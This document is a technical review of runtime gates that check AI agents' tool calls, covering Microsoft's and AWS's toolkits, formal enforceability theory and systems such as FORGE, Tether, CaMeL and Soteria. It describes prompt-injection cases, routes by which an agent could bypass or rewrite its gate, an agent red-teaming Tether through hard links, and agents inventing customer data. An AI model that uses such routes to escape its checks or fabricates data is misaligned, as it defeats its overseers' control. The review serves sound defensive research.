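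The Agent Control Specification defines eight points where a rule can intervene: when the agent starts and shuts down, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each call to the model or to a tool. At each point a rule can allow the step, warn, deny it or escalate it, and the system can also redact part of the content. P2 belongs immediately before a tool call. A rule after a tool call could check an incoming invoice for hidden instructions before its text enters the prompt.

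The rule bases its verdict on a snapshot of the session, which the specification relies on the agent's program to supply. The snapshot can contain earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data the agent has handled, so it could include the running total for P2. But if the program omits the morning's 300 euros, the rule will find that 250 is less than 500 and allow the payment.

Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the organisation. A rule checked before each tool call blocks messages to outside addresses, and the same rule file produces the same verdict in agents written in two programming languages. This covers the part of P1 about recipients. The part about personal data can be handled with an annotation, a result that a classifier or another judge has already produced.

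AgentCore gained a comparable option in June 2026, when its gate began to use classifiers that check for prompt injection and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). AWS's *Limitations* notes that Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards, which are too crude to recognise most kinds of personal data. Both companies describe their gates as deterministic, and the same inputs do produce the same verdict, but a verdict that relies on a classifier's estimate can be no more reliable than that estimate.

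### How much time a gate takes

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) timed the toolkit on an ordinary Windows computer. The table gives the results in milliseconds.

| | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Action without any checks | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| With a policy check | 0.0086 | 0.0321 |
| With policy, trust and privilege checks and a log entry | 0.0690 | 0.4160 |

A model call typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so even the slowest of these times is negligible by comparison. The number of rules has little effect on speed, and with 100 rules the median policy check took 0.0193 milliseconds. Writing the log accounts for about two thirds of the time in the last row.

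The benchmark ran in a single process, without using a network or reading from storage. A gate for P2 has to look up what the plumber has already received, probably in a database on another machine, and that lookup could easily take longer than everything in the table. The figures also exclude the time taken by any classifier a rule calls and any person who decides on an escalated action. Microsoft estimates 5 to 50 milliseconds for messages between agents on different machines, mostly for network traffic and cryptographic checks.

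Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports a delay below 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The benchmark supports that figure for the policy check alone, but the delay was about four times as long with all the checks and logging included. Either delay is too short to matter for a task like paying invoices. Slowness could justify rejecting gates only where calls are very frequent or the gate uses a slow classifier.

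### What Microsoft concedes

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit governs an agent's actions, not its reasoning. The toolkit can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it does not detect when the text passed to a permitted tool is invented or when an injected instruction has corrupted the agent's reasoning.

Information can also leak through a combination of actions that are each allowed. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post messages in a chat service, and so can post the customer list in a public channel. The toolkit also doesn't track or cancel credentials, so an agent that receives an email token for one task may still hold it during the next, when it has no need to send email.

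The toolkit is middleware, ordinary software that runs between the agent and its tools. It does not run in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what every program can do. Microsoft explains that the operating-system terms in the toolkit's documentation, such as "kernel" and "signals", are metaphors. Microsoft's *Architecture* places the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that executes the agent's code. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container with the toolkit inside.

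The most practical concession is that the toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded, although it blocks an action when a check goes wrong. A developer can install it, forget the policy files and see the agent listed as "governed" on a dashboard even though nothing restricts the agent. For production, Microsoft advises using a strict mode that denies anything no rule allows, and it provides a command that shows which policies are loaded. AgentCore, by contrast, blocks everything until a rule permits it, once a deployer has attached a policy engine to a gateway in enforcing mode.

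### Conditions for an enforcement point

Security engineers worked out the requirements for this kind of checkpoint long before AI agents existed. In 1972 a planning study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it is authorised to do. The study was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access to a computer, and an agent that has taken instructions from a stranger's email poses much the same threat. The study required the reference monitor to check every access, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

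Complete coverage is probably the hardest of these to achieve for an agent with general-purpose tools. AgentCore checks tool traffic through its gateway, and Microsoft's toolkit checks calls through a framework's extension points. A shell, like the browser login mentioned earlier, could let the payments assistant bypass either one. A deployer can use containment to close that route, by blocking every network destination except the gateway and keeping the bank's credentials there, so that the assistant can't pay anyone without a check. The gate then distinguishes permitted transfers from forbidden ones, which the network block cannot do.

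Controls have to apply as soon as the agent's software starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code ran it while starting up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

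Protection against tampering depends partly on where the gate runs. AgentCore stores and evaluates its rules outside the agent's code, so nothing the model writes in a tool call changes them. Anyone with the right AWS permissions can still edit the rules, so a deployer who gave the agent those permissions would let it rewrite its own limits. Microsoft's toolkit runs in the same Python process as the agent. An ordinary tool call can't alter the toolkit, but an agent able to run its own Python code in that process probably could. The recommended container would then protect the rest of the computer but not the toolkit, which runs inside the container with the agent.

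As for size, the 1972 study judged one commercial operating system of its day, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large to check completely. Cedar does well by this standard. It has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so every evaluation ends and software can analyse the rules exhaustively. The gateway, login system and payment record around it are much bigger. Microsoft's toolkit comes with more than 9,500 tests, according to Help Net Security, but tests cover only some of the possible situations. The VM software that Anthropic relies on is trusted because it has survived years of attacks, which is good evidence but not the complete analysis that the study required.

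When a gate relies on a judge's scores, no one can check those scores the way they can check the gate's rule. Somebody could verify in an afternoon that the rule blocks every email to an unapproved recipient if the judge scores it above 0.8 for personal data, but the best available evidence about the scores' accuracy is the judge's error rate.

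## Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a gate that checks every call and resists tampering can enforce only certain kinds of rules. It must decide on each action before the action takes effect, without knowing what the agent will do next, which makes some rules impossible to enforce. Other rules depend on facts that no log contains.

### Safety properties and rules about the future

A trace that violates a safety property such as P2 or P3 does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. The trace up to that point is called a bad prefix. For P2, a bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes a recipient's total for the day above 500 euros. For P3, it ends with the first email or payment after the user revokes access.

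Other rules require something to happen eventually, such as "Every payment is eventually confirmed." Computer scientists call these liveness properties. If the assistant paid the plumber a year ago and still hasn't sent a confirmation, it could send one tomorrow. The rule therefore has no bad prefixes, and no finite log can prove a violation.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor which can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls are monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can observe the steps of the current run, but not the program's future steps or the other runs it might have had. Any rule it enforces must therefore apply to each run separately. If the rule forbids a partial run, it must also forbid every continuation, because the program might stop before it repairs the problem. Every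 forbidden run must also be recognisable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never stop it. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

A ban on leaking information fails the condition that compliance can be judged from each run on its own. Suppose the assistant writes to a client, "I can't make Tuesday." Whether this reveals a hospital appointment mentioned in the inbox depends on what the assistant would have written without that appointment, which a single trace can't show. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a rule stricter than a ban on leaks. Such a rule prevents leaks but can also block harmless actions.

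Adding a deadline can turn a rule about the future into a safety property. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" has bad prefixes, and a log can show that the assistant broke it. But a gate can't enforce it, because the violation happens when the assistant does nothing and time passes. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can only observe a deadline passing. A deployer could instead forbid new payments while any earlier one is more than 24 hours overdue for confirmation. A gate can enforce that rule, but doing so won't get the last payment confirmed.

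### The exact limit for a gate

Schneider's result goes in only one direction, since some safety properties have no monitor that enforces them. Ray gives an exact characterisation for gates that check an agent's tool calls, where an executed call may be impossible to take back. It rests on two requirements:

- A gate is sound if the executed actions obey the policy whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything in a run whose proposed actions all obey the policy.

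A gate enforces a policy if and only if it is both sound and transparent. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for P2 and one that allows everything is transparent.

Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that the gate gets correct answers to a fixed list of factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. The gate can then enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to determine, after each action, whether the history is still free of violations. The theorem excludes only the policy that permits no trace.

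One direction of the proof constructs the gate. It runs the recogniser alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The executed history therefore never contains a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. A run that obeys the policy has no bad prefixes, so the gate never blocks any of its actions.

Conversely, nothing else is enforceable. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless trace breaks it even though every finite initial part of that trace could have continued into a compliant one. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one action at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as in a compliant run that has been identical so far. A transparent gate must allow the action in the compliant run, so it allows the action here too. It therefore allows the whole forbidden trace and is not sound. Making the gate's decisions random does not avoid this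 problem. The gate must also be able to tell whether a finite history is permitted, because any working gate already does this by allowing every action if the history is permitted and stopping at the first violation if not.

Ray's gate can't enforce the confirmation rule. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, because blocking it would interfere with runs in which the assistant would have confirmed it. If no confirmation follows, the money has already gone. Older theory describes monitors that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide at once. Letting the gate replace one call with another doesn't extend the range of policies it can enforce.

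The formal version has a small flaw. Ray defines soundness using only violations that a finite prefix can show, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for the confirmation rule. The proof needs the broader definition given above, which also covers endless traces, and the theorem holds under that definition.

P2 and P3 pass the test. P2 needs only the running totals and the clock described earlier, and P3 needs only a flag that changes when the user revokes access. P3 has the same structure as Schneider's example, a two-state monitor that prevents a program from sending messages once it has read a file.

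The theorem would also cover P1 if some check could determine correctly, for every email, whether the body contains personal data. Only a fallible judge can determine this, so the guarantee for P1 can only be statistical.

### Why a gate needs the history

A rule about a single call can't prevent leaks like the one Microsoft describes, in which an agent reads a customer database and then posts the contents in a chat channel. Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example with an external email. Ordinary access control can stop the leak by removing either permission, but then the agent probably can't do its job. It has no way to allow each action while forbidding the combination.

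Schneider's two-state monitor can forbid the combination, but it would block every email the payments assistant tried to send after first opening the inbox, including the plumber's confirmation. No monitor can enforce the exact rule against leaks, so designers have to use a stricter rule, and they try to find one that blocks as little legitimate work as possible. Three designs from 2026 do this by recording where data has gone, each in more detail than the last.

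### Policies as functions of the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The function outputs a number from 0 to 1, read as the probability that the action would break the policy. Access control is a special case that ignores the path. Written instructions don't meet the definition because they don't evaluate anything.

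Their policy against leaks gives every data access a sensitivity level. An external message's score is the highest level the agent has accessed so far, divided by the maximum level. On a scale of 0 to 5, once an agent has opened a level-4 record, every later external email scores at least 0.8. The gate doesn't need to reread the path each time, because it can store the highest level so far, along with a few other values such as the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

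With the shared record, a gate can detect violations that no single agent commits. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory and trading businesses separate. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the two together may breach that separation even though each stays within its own permissions.

When several policies apply, the framework combines their scores π₁ to πₖ into

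v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ).

Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9. This equals the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and two policies that respond to the same leak would count it twice. The paper reports no implementation or experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate such scores would be. The leak policy is still coarse. After the agent opens the level-4 record, the policy gives a harmless confirmation to the plumber the same score as an email containing the record.

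### A graph of what influenced what

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) replaces the path with a graph. Its system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and tool result as a point, and draws an arrow from one point to another if the first may have influenced the second. Before an action runs, the gate follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have contributed to it.

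Deployers write the rules in Datalog, a database query language that allows a definition to refer to itself. In simplified notation, a rule against leaks could begin like this:

```
deny(x)     if  external(x), tainted(x), secret(x)
tainted(x)  if  untrusted_source(x)
tainted(x)  if  influenced_by(x, y), tainted(y)
```

The last line passes the taint along any number of arrows, and similar lines do the same for `secret`. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions, opens a confidential file and then proposes an email to an outside address. The arrows lead back from the email to both the document and the file, so the gate blocks the email. It would allow an email influenced by only one of them.

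For a single agent, this graph may add little to the path. FORGE assumes that each message from a model depends on everything in its prompt, so in one long conversation almost every action depends on almost everything before it. The graph is more useful when several agents work in parallel with separate prompts. A secret that one of them reads doesn't affect another's emails unless information has passed between them.

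In a small test of the leak scenario, GPT-4.1-mini with a written instruction not to leak data sent a top-secret document to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. A larger test used GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions. Each setup went through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times. All four setups shown here also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

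| Added protection | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The information-flow rules forbid consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The provenance rules check whether the user asked for the action's effect and where details such as the destination came from. The provenance rules stopped almost as many attacks as the information-flow rules and let the agent complete nearly twice as many harmless tasks, so the choice of substitute rule matters a great deal. But they still reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed by about 21 percentage points. FORGE would also probably prevent fewer attacks on newer models than on GPT-4o, because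 newer models resist more of these attacks unaided.

FORGE's guarantee, like any gate's, requires complete coverage, and it also requires the facts supplied to the rules to be accurate. An unnecessary arrow only makes the gate stricter, but a missing one can let a leak through. Attackers can also try to influence the facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules that make finer distinctions depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to. For example, if the payments assistant may pay any account that an earlier email names as the plumber's, an attacker only has to send such an email first.

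### Labels on files

Both designs assume the gate can tell from a tool call what the call will do. That is reasonable for `transfer(recipient, amount)`, but not for a shell command that runs a script, because the script can read any file and contact any server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the command and checking its effects before they become permanent.

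Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. While the command runs, Tether records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and translates them into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload". If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

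The policy relies on labels attached to files. In the paper's example, a company's server inventory is labelled as sensitive and a status report as public. Tether lets the agent upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, and the sensitive label moves with the data. Tether now blocks the same upload command. The label would also have followed the data through any number of intermediate files. Reading a sensitive file taints the agent because the contents enter its prompt, but copying one does not, so an agent can move sensitive files around and still upload public ones.

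The rules are written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The benchmark policy has 24 rules, and the team proved seven properties of it, including that data labelled secret never reaches a machine outside the local network. The proofs cover every sequence of permitted actions, however long. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so the model's mistakes can't produce a false proof.

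Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. They compared Tether with two configurations of Claude Code's auto mode, one with its default rules and one with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
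| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Giving auto mode the exact rules reduced its false alarms but did not make it apply them consistently. It sometimes allowed requests to servers not on the approved list. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which cannot be detected by reading the command line.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. This excludes runs that used databases or background processes, which the current version can block but not follow in detail. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by inspecting content. For example, an agent that adds a malicious line to a file it is allowed to edit doesn't move any data in a way the labels forbid. The team also refined the policy by testing it repeatedly on benchmark runs, so the policy may perform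 worse on new tasks.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which some deployers would want to block. Another 17 came from commands, such as a text search across the whole disk, that opened secret or sensitive files. Tether can't determine whether a program used what it read, so it assumes the program did.

The Lean proofs cover the simple actions, but not whether Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. The team had an agent try to get around an early version, and the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, none of the attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the translation now works, but weaker than a proof.

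### Separating the plan from the data

FORGE and Tether leave the agent loop unchanged and check its output, while Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) changes the loop. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends CaMeL's design.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, without reading any untrusted content. A quarantined model extracts specific values from emails and documents but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and stores each extracted value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.

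For the payments assistant, the plan might be to fetch last night's invoices, have the quarantined model extract an account number and an amount from each, and make the transfers. An invoice that contains the words "forward the inbox to this address" can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. The invoice can still supply a false account number. As a second defence, CaMeL checks the origin of each value when the plan calls a tool, so a rule could refuse any transfer to an account number taken from an email unless the account belongs to a known supplier. These protections make the assistant less flexible, because the planning model can't change the plan in response to the emails.

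A written plan also makes it possible to check some rules about the future. Schneider's limit applies to monitors that observe one run, and he explicitly excluded methods that analyse a program's code to learn about all its possible runs. CaMeLoT uses such a method. Before any tool runs, it converts the plan into a finite map of possible steps and checks rules such as "every incident ticket that is opened is eventually closed". If a branch breaks the rule, CaMeLoT prompts the planning model for a new plan and includes a description of that branch. It may reject some safe plans because it doesn't calculate how many times a loop will repeat. An approved plan contains the closing step on every path, but the ticketing system could still fail at that step.

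### Checking a set of rules in advance

The more expressive rules are, the harder it is to tell whether they do what their author intended. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything. For example, a rule against sending email after a certain event might look reassuring in a policy file, but it would have no effect if no system reported that event.

Ray proves that no method can answer this question for every rule in a sufficiently rich policy language. A language with two counters is rich enough if its rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. A program with two such counters can carry out any computation, so Ray constructs a rule that blocks an action only if a given program eventually halts. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The rule is still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to update its counters after each action.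 Tether's proofs show that individual rule sets can still be analysed.

The question becomes decidable in a more restricted language, where counters can only go up, rules can compare a counter only with a fixed number, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. This language can express P2, P3, rate limits and rules that require a login before access.

P2 shows why these restrictions help. Once a recipient's total exceeds 500 euros, it can't come down, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as one value. If totals are in whole euros, that leaves 502 values to consider instead of infinitely many. Recipients don't affect one another, so if any run breaks the limit, some run with a single recipient does too. Each day has its own counter, so no counter has to be lowered at midnight. The remaining search is finite, although it can take a very long time for large rule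 sets.

Some ordinary business rules fall outside this language. If refunds reduce the amount that counts towards P2, the total can go down as well as up. A rule that a supplier may never receive more than it has invoiced compares two running totals, and Ray shows that such comparisons can make the question undecidable again. A gate could enforce either rule, but Ray's method could not check it in advance. A deployer who wants that check could give each supplier a fixed annual limit instead, which would sometimes block a legitimate invoice.

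## Turning a policy into a checkable rule, and what blocking costs

A gate that enforces its rule perfectly can still leave an agent badly governed. The rule may differ from what the policy's writers meant, or the gate may block so many actions that the agent finishes little of its work. Several recent studies measure these problems, mostly with simulated customers of an airline and a shop.

### From plain words to a formula

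"Check flown status before cancelling" is a rule for the airline agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, translate it into a formula that a program can test against a trace. In slightly simplified notation, it is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

The agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already called the tool NoFlown for that reservation and received "true", which means that the passenger has not yet taken any of the flights. Leaving out any of these conditions when translating the policy produces a weaker rule.

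| Omitted condition | A run that would then pass |
|---|---|
| c′ ≺ c (the check came earlier) | The agent cancels the booking and checks it afterwards |
| Same reservation | The agent checks one booking and cancels another |
| Result is "true" | The agent learns that the passenger has already flown, and cancels anyway |

The last condition is probably the easiest to forget, because the plain-language rule says only to check, and a human employee would infer the rest.

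Even the full formula allows some runs the airline would not want. If the check succeeds at 9:00, the flight leaves at 9:30 and the agent cancels at 10:00, the trace still conforms. The formula also depends on how the tools work. In the version that He and colleagues tested, the agent gives the checking tool a list of flights, so the formula must also require that those flights are the ones on the reservation the agent cancels.

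Some of the paper's other formulas omit part of the policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount, and a separate formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay. Another formula lets the agent cancel any insured booking, although a sample plan in the paper also requires a health or weather reason. A rule for database work requires every deletion command to contain the word WHERE, which normally limits the deletion to certain rows. The command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1=1` contains that word but deletes every row.

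Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give a similar example from their system, Agent-C. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment ID containing the text "gift_card", so it checks neither that the card exists nor that it belongs to the customer, though the refund tool might catch a false ID. Kamath and colleagues describe the formula as a faithful translation, and it does correctly handle their test case, in which a customer tries to divert a refund to PayPal.

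### How often a machine translation keeps its meaning

Writing such formulas takes expertise, so many researchers have language models do it. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues identify this translation as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They report that on one benchmark, GPT-4o without special training kept the original meaning in only 24.8% of its translations into a planning language. The best model trained on the task did so in 34.2%.

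In the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a description of a simple puzzle, such as stacking blocks into towers, and writes the starting position and the goal in a formal planning language. The benchmark then compares the result with a correct version. Because the same puzzle can be written in many ways, it converts both versions into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match.

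Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a puzzle that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. The fact that a translation runs is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. If a policy is translated into the wrong formula, a verifier that uses the formula can approve a harmful plan. Zuo and colleagues could detect the errors because they had a correct version of every puzzle, but a deployer with a new policy has no correct formula to compare against.

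The 24.8% is a poor estimate of how often a model would mistranslate a business rule. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. About four fifths of the puzzles in the dataset contain more than 40 facts, and one wrong fact can make the whole translation wrong. The rule about flown status has only a few conditions. But policies are often vaguer than puzzles about blocks.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this range "Very Low", the bottom grade on a scale borrowed from medicine, because it comes from one benchmark in a narrow domain. The grade means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Seven of the review's nine main claims received the same grade. The review also has weaknesses, because one person did the original screening and a repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten relevant earlier studies that the first search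 missed.

### Machine drafting and human validation

He and colleagues have a language model draft the formulas from the policy and the tool definitions. The model also writes a contract for each tool, which states what the inputs must satisfy and what the tool returns. People then correct the draft and go through the policy clause by clause, checking that at least one formula covers every rule that governs changes to data and that a program could enforce from the trace. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

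This procedure is good at finding clauses that have no formula, but less reliable at finding formulas that are too weak. For example, the compensation clause has a formula that still permits the wrong amount. The procedure also leaves out rules that depend on facts a trace can't establish, such as whether a customer's stated reason for cancelling is true.

When auditing the results of their experiments, He and colleagues still had to correct formulas that misstated the policy and add missing ones. Their benchmark had a known correct outcome for every task. A deployer would have to find such errors in live use, where a rule that is too strict produces complaints but one that is too loose may go unnoticed.

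### The "verifier tax"

Even when a formula is correct, the agent may be unable to finish its work after a refusal. The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench gives the agent a written policy and counts a task as successful if the final database matches the correct one.

Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. Each model ran every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 runs in total. In the first set-up, the model acted alone. The second added a planning step and a verifier that reviewed each action before it took effect. The third also put explicit policy rules into the verifier's instructions. The verifier was the same language model in a different role, so it could make mistakes. After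 three refusals in one turn, the agent's latest proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

A script then searched the logs for violations: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, or using invented data. In the shop tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's violating actions. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks were completed correctly without a violation. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and the percentage completed safely, with and without the policy-based verifier.

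| Model and domain | Completed, alone | Completed safely, alone | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The rate of safe completion was already close to zero when the models acted alone, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rate. These figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study, which says that enforcement reduces safe completion. Dantas and colleagues also rate this evidence "Very Low". Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra conversation and computing. The set-ups with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

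Refusals alone also seem to have lowered the success rate only slightly. In the set-ups with a verifier, 21.3% of runs with no refusals or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs that had refusals but no tool errors.

The larger problem was invented data, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. In one, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the system accepted the search, and the agent completed the task. No verifier was active in that run, but the verifier would probably have allowed the search, because it was instructed to approve every tool that looks up a customer. The 94.1% therefore probably covers the violations the verifier could recognise, rather than everything the script later found. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed check that every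 identifier in a call has appeared earlier in the session, which would improve the specification more than the blocking.

### Gates that raised task success

Blocking a forbidden action makes some tasks succeed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools do not enforce the policy. For instance, the cancellation tool cancels a reservation even if the policy forbids it. Of the failures by an agent using GPT-4o mini, 78% were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

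Reddy and colleagues added four gates that check the airline's database before each change and give the agent a reason for any refusal. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat with different random seeds. The agent also became more consistent, and its estimated chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%.

The benchmark scores the final database, so one forbidden cancellation can fail the whole task. When the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged, refusing the cancellation both follows the policy and avoids that failure. In one such task, the customer makes false claims to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The false claims had no effect on the gate because it relied on the airline's records instead of what the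 customer said.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 refusals. In the other 40, its rule was too strict and it blocked a change that the benchmark's correct solution includes. Sah's verifier had the opposite problem, missing violations because its instructions were too loose.

The gain also depends on the tools. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, and success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks with a set of gates, which could be due to chance. A correct refusal also doesn't always lead to a finished task. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2%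 to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment.

### Replacing a forbidden call

After an ordinary refusal, the agent has to work out a permitted action for itself. Agent-C helps by having the model generate another call before anything runs. It adds each proposed call to the trace and uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to check whether any continuation would satisfy the specification. If none would, the model has to try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument. Commercial models don't allow that much control, so they have to generate a new call. If the attempts run out, Agent-C reports an error without running the forbidden call.

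Suppose a customer asks about an order before identifying themselves. The model proposes to look up the order, the solver finds that no identity check came first, and Agent-C steers the model towards making that check.

Kamath and colleagues report that on τ-bench, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in line with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that share rose much more on the shop tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%. With DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge whether actions follow the policy, Qwen3-32B completed only 9.6% of the same tasks. Depending on how they work, external checks can evidently more than double the share of tasks an agent completes or cut it by more than half.

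### Checking the plan before the first action

A gate checks one call at a time, so an agent may be blocked partway through a task, after it has made changes. For example, it might cancel a customer's old booking and then find that the policy forbids the new one. Soteria, like CaMeLoT in the previous section, reduces this risk by checking a plan before any tool runs.

The model writes the plan as a small program with branches. To handle a cancellation request, it might look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and otherwise decline. Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs, then checks that on every path through the plan, each call has valid inputs, execution never gets stuck, and the formulas hold. This check doesn't require the booking time, because it covers both branches. In this example, Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation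 without checking flown status. Soteria rejects the plan and sends the failed rule back to the model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

Plan checking also covers required later steps, which a gate can't enforce. For example, Soteria rejects a plan if the agent could write a file and finish without reading it back.

An agent may still depart from an approved plan, and some plans never pass every check. Soteria therefore also has a gate that tests each call against the same formulas. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can return to the remaining steps of the plan instead of improvising.

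He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. These were the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. Conformance was 100% throughout. The success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a formula, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best of four alternatives, one of which was no guard. The table gives results for two of the models, in percent.

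| Model and tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without violations, no guard | Completed without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, shop | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Toolathlon | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
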